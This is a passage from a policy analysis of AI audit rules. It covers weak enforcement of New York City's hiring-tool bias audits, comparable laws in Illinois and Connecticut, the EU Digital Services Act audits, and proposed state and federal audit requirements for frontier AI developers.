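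The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt give the same figure and say the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

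The 17 problems were potential violations, and one company could account for several. But such a large difference on the same material is good evidence that the department's review was superficial. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help with technical questions.

Another weakness was that the 32 companies in the sample came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. A review of those companies can find faulty audits, but not employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

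The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller found.

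Its argument about evidence is weak. The law hides most violations from the people affected, so a department that waits for complaints will have little evidence however many employers break the law. *Null Compliance* had attributed part of the difficulty to the law, saying that it gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the department can act without one but rarely does. Timko and Schmidt's account is useful for these details, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

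### New York since the audit, and other states

The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. The city has given the department more money and staff, and the department has a new research and analytics division. Its priorities include algorithmic decision-making, along with issues such as personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

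These changes partly remove the department's excuse about resources, but they don't change who decides whether a tool needs an audit. The department had also let its public information go out of date. In August 2026, its web page on the law, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still gave July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin" and listed only events from May 2023.

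Other states have not copied the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell employees when they use it. The law does not require an audit, whereas New York City requires one but sets no standard for the results. Illinois employers still have a reason to test their tools, because not knowing that a tool discriminates is no defense, but they don't have to disclose what they find.

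Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no audits. When deciding a discrimination claim, courts there may consider whether the employer tested for bias and how good the testing was. This gives employers some reward for an honest audit, whereas New York employers who publish a bad result mostly expose themselves to lawsuits.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

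The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's dispute over who needs an audit. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. This makes it easy to tell when a designated company hasn't published a report.

The auditor must also assess whether the company has met its duties under the Act and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes. The company then has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential information. The Commission can investigate on its own initiative and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

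The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before it, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. The fee can't depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as in a voluntary audit.

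A precise standard makes an auditor's verdict easier to check, but a company can meet it and still cause harm through practices it doesn't cover. In the study of simulated teenagers on TikTok, most of the promotions fell outside the Act's ban on profiled advertising to minors. An auditor who checked only the legal duty could therefore give a positive opinion even if the advertising still closely followed a teenager's interests.

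### Rules that already apply to frontier developers

Lawmakers have recently turned to audits of the companies that build the most capable generative models. Several of the measures are only bills or instructions to prepare for later laws.

| Measure | Status | Role for outside auditors or evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments |
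| EU code of practice | In use since 2025, voluntary | Independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Yearly independent audits of frontier developers |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Standards for auditors and a state register |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A study of how to license auditors |
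| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |

SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must disclose the role of outside evaluators, but it can comply by stating that they had no role. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The paper adds that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

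SB 53 improves on New York's law by allowing penalties for developers that make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it shares another of that law's weaknesses, which is that each company sets most of its own standard. Outsiders can check whether a developer follows its published framework, but a developer can easily comply with a vague one.

Developers that sign up to the EU's code of practice agree to have independent outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies, much as New York employers judge whether their tools need an audit. Unlike those employers, the developer has to report to the EU's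 AI Office, so a regulator can see and question its reasons.

These evaluators test a model rather than its developer, so their work is only one part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should also cover the risks a developer creates by using models internally, before or without releasing them. Someone who tests only the finished product could miss those risks.

### Three states prepare for compulsory audits

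The three states' new laws cover different parts of the task. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (October 2026) describes the laws favourably, but the group advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access, record keeping and the publication of results. Developers must also publish and update a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty falls on the company that builds the system and can open it to inspection, whereas New York places it on employers, who usually rent the software and can't show an auditor its code or training data. What the Illinois audits achieve will depend on how demanding the frameworks are. If auditors only check that a company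 has kept its own promises, they could approve a weak framework because the company follows it.

California's new laws concern the auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for organisations that verify AI developers' safety claims. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. New York has no standards or register for auditors, and an auditor there can present random numbers as a bias audit without risking any licence.

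Registration could also do harm if officials interpret "audit" broadly. Many of the audits that exposed serious faults, such as Gender Shades and ProPublica's study of COMPAS, came from researchers and journalists who had no contract with the developer. A rule meant to exclude incompetent contractors should not require these independent auditors to ask a state for permission. Virginia has time to consider this problem because HB 797 only asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A bill could follow in early 2027.

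### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of these laws. Six House members, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was sent to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, OpenAI supported "parts of" the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

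The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It divides the larger developers into two classes by their revenue and spending on AI over three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
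| Main question for the outsider | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Who can answer it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation with a federal licence |

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it complies with its published framework. This resembles the weaker arrangement under SB 53, in which a company writes its own standard, except that a federal official would set minimum requirements for the framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are good enough. New York does not require this kind of judgment, since an auditor there can calculate an impact ratio without saying whether it is acceptable.

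The bill's definition of "acceptable" is open to dispute. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Catastrophic risk covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that expects enormous benefits could justify a very dangerous model. Auditors would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, and two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

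The bill gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a licensed organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not act on. In New York, an auditor who overlooks a serious problem faces no comparable penalty. The bill's rule might also encourage auditors to protect themselves with long lists of warnings, which would make it harder for officials to recognise the important ones.

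Deciding which companies need an audit should be easier than in New York, because few companies can spend $1 billion on AI development. But the test also depends on how much computation a developer used for training, which outsiders usually can't measure. If a company publishes no audit and doesn't disclose its training computation, researchers again couldn't tell whether it had broken the law. A regulator would need the power to demand the company's records to find out.

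The official in charge could raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so dangerous models that developers train more efficiently could be exempt from the audit until Congress changes the law.

The sponsors want a single national standard to replace differing state rules on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A single standard would spare developers overlapping audits, but it could also displace Illinois's requirement, which would reduce protection unless the federal audits were at least as thorough. Because the audits under both laws concern catastrophes, job applicants would not learn from them whether a chatbot treats them fairly. A New York employer that uses that chatbot to rank applicants would still decide for itself whether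 Local Law 144 applies.
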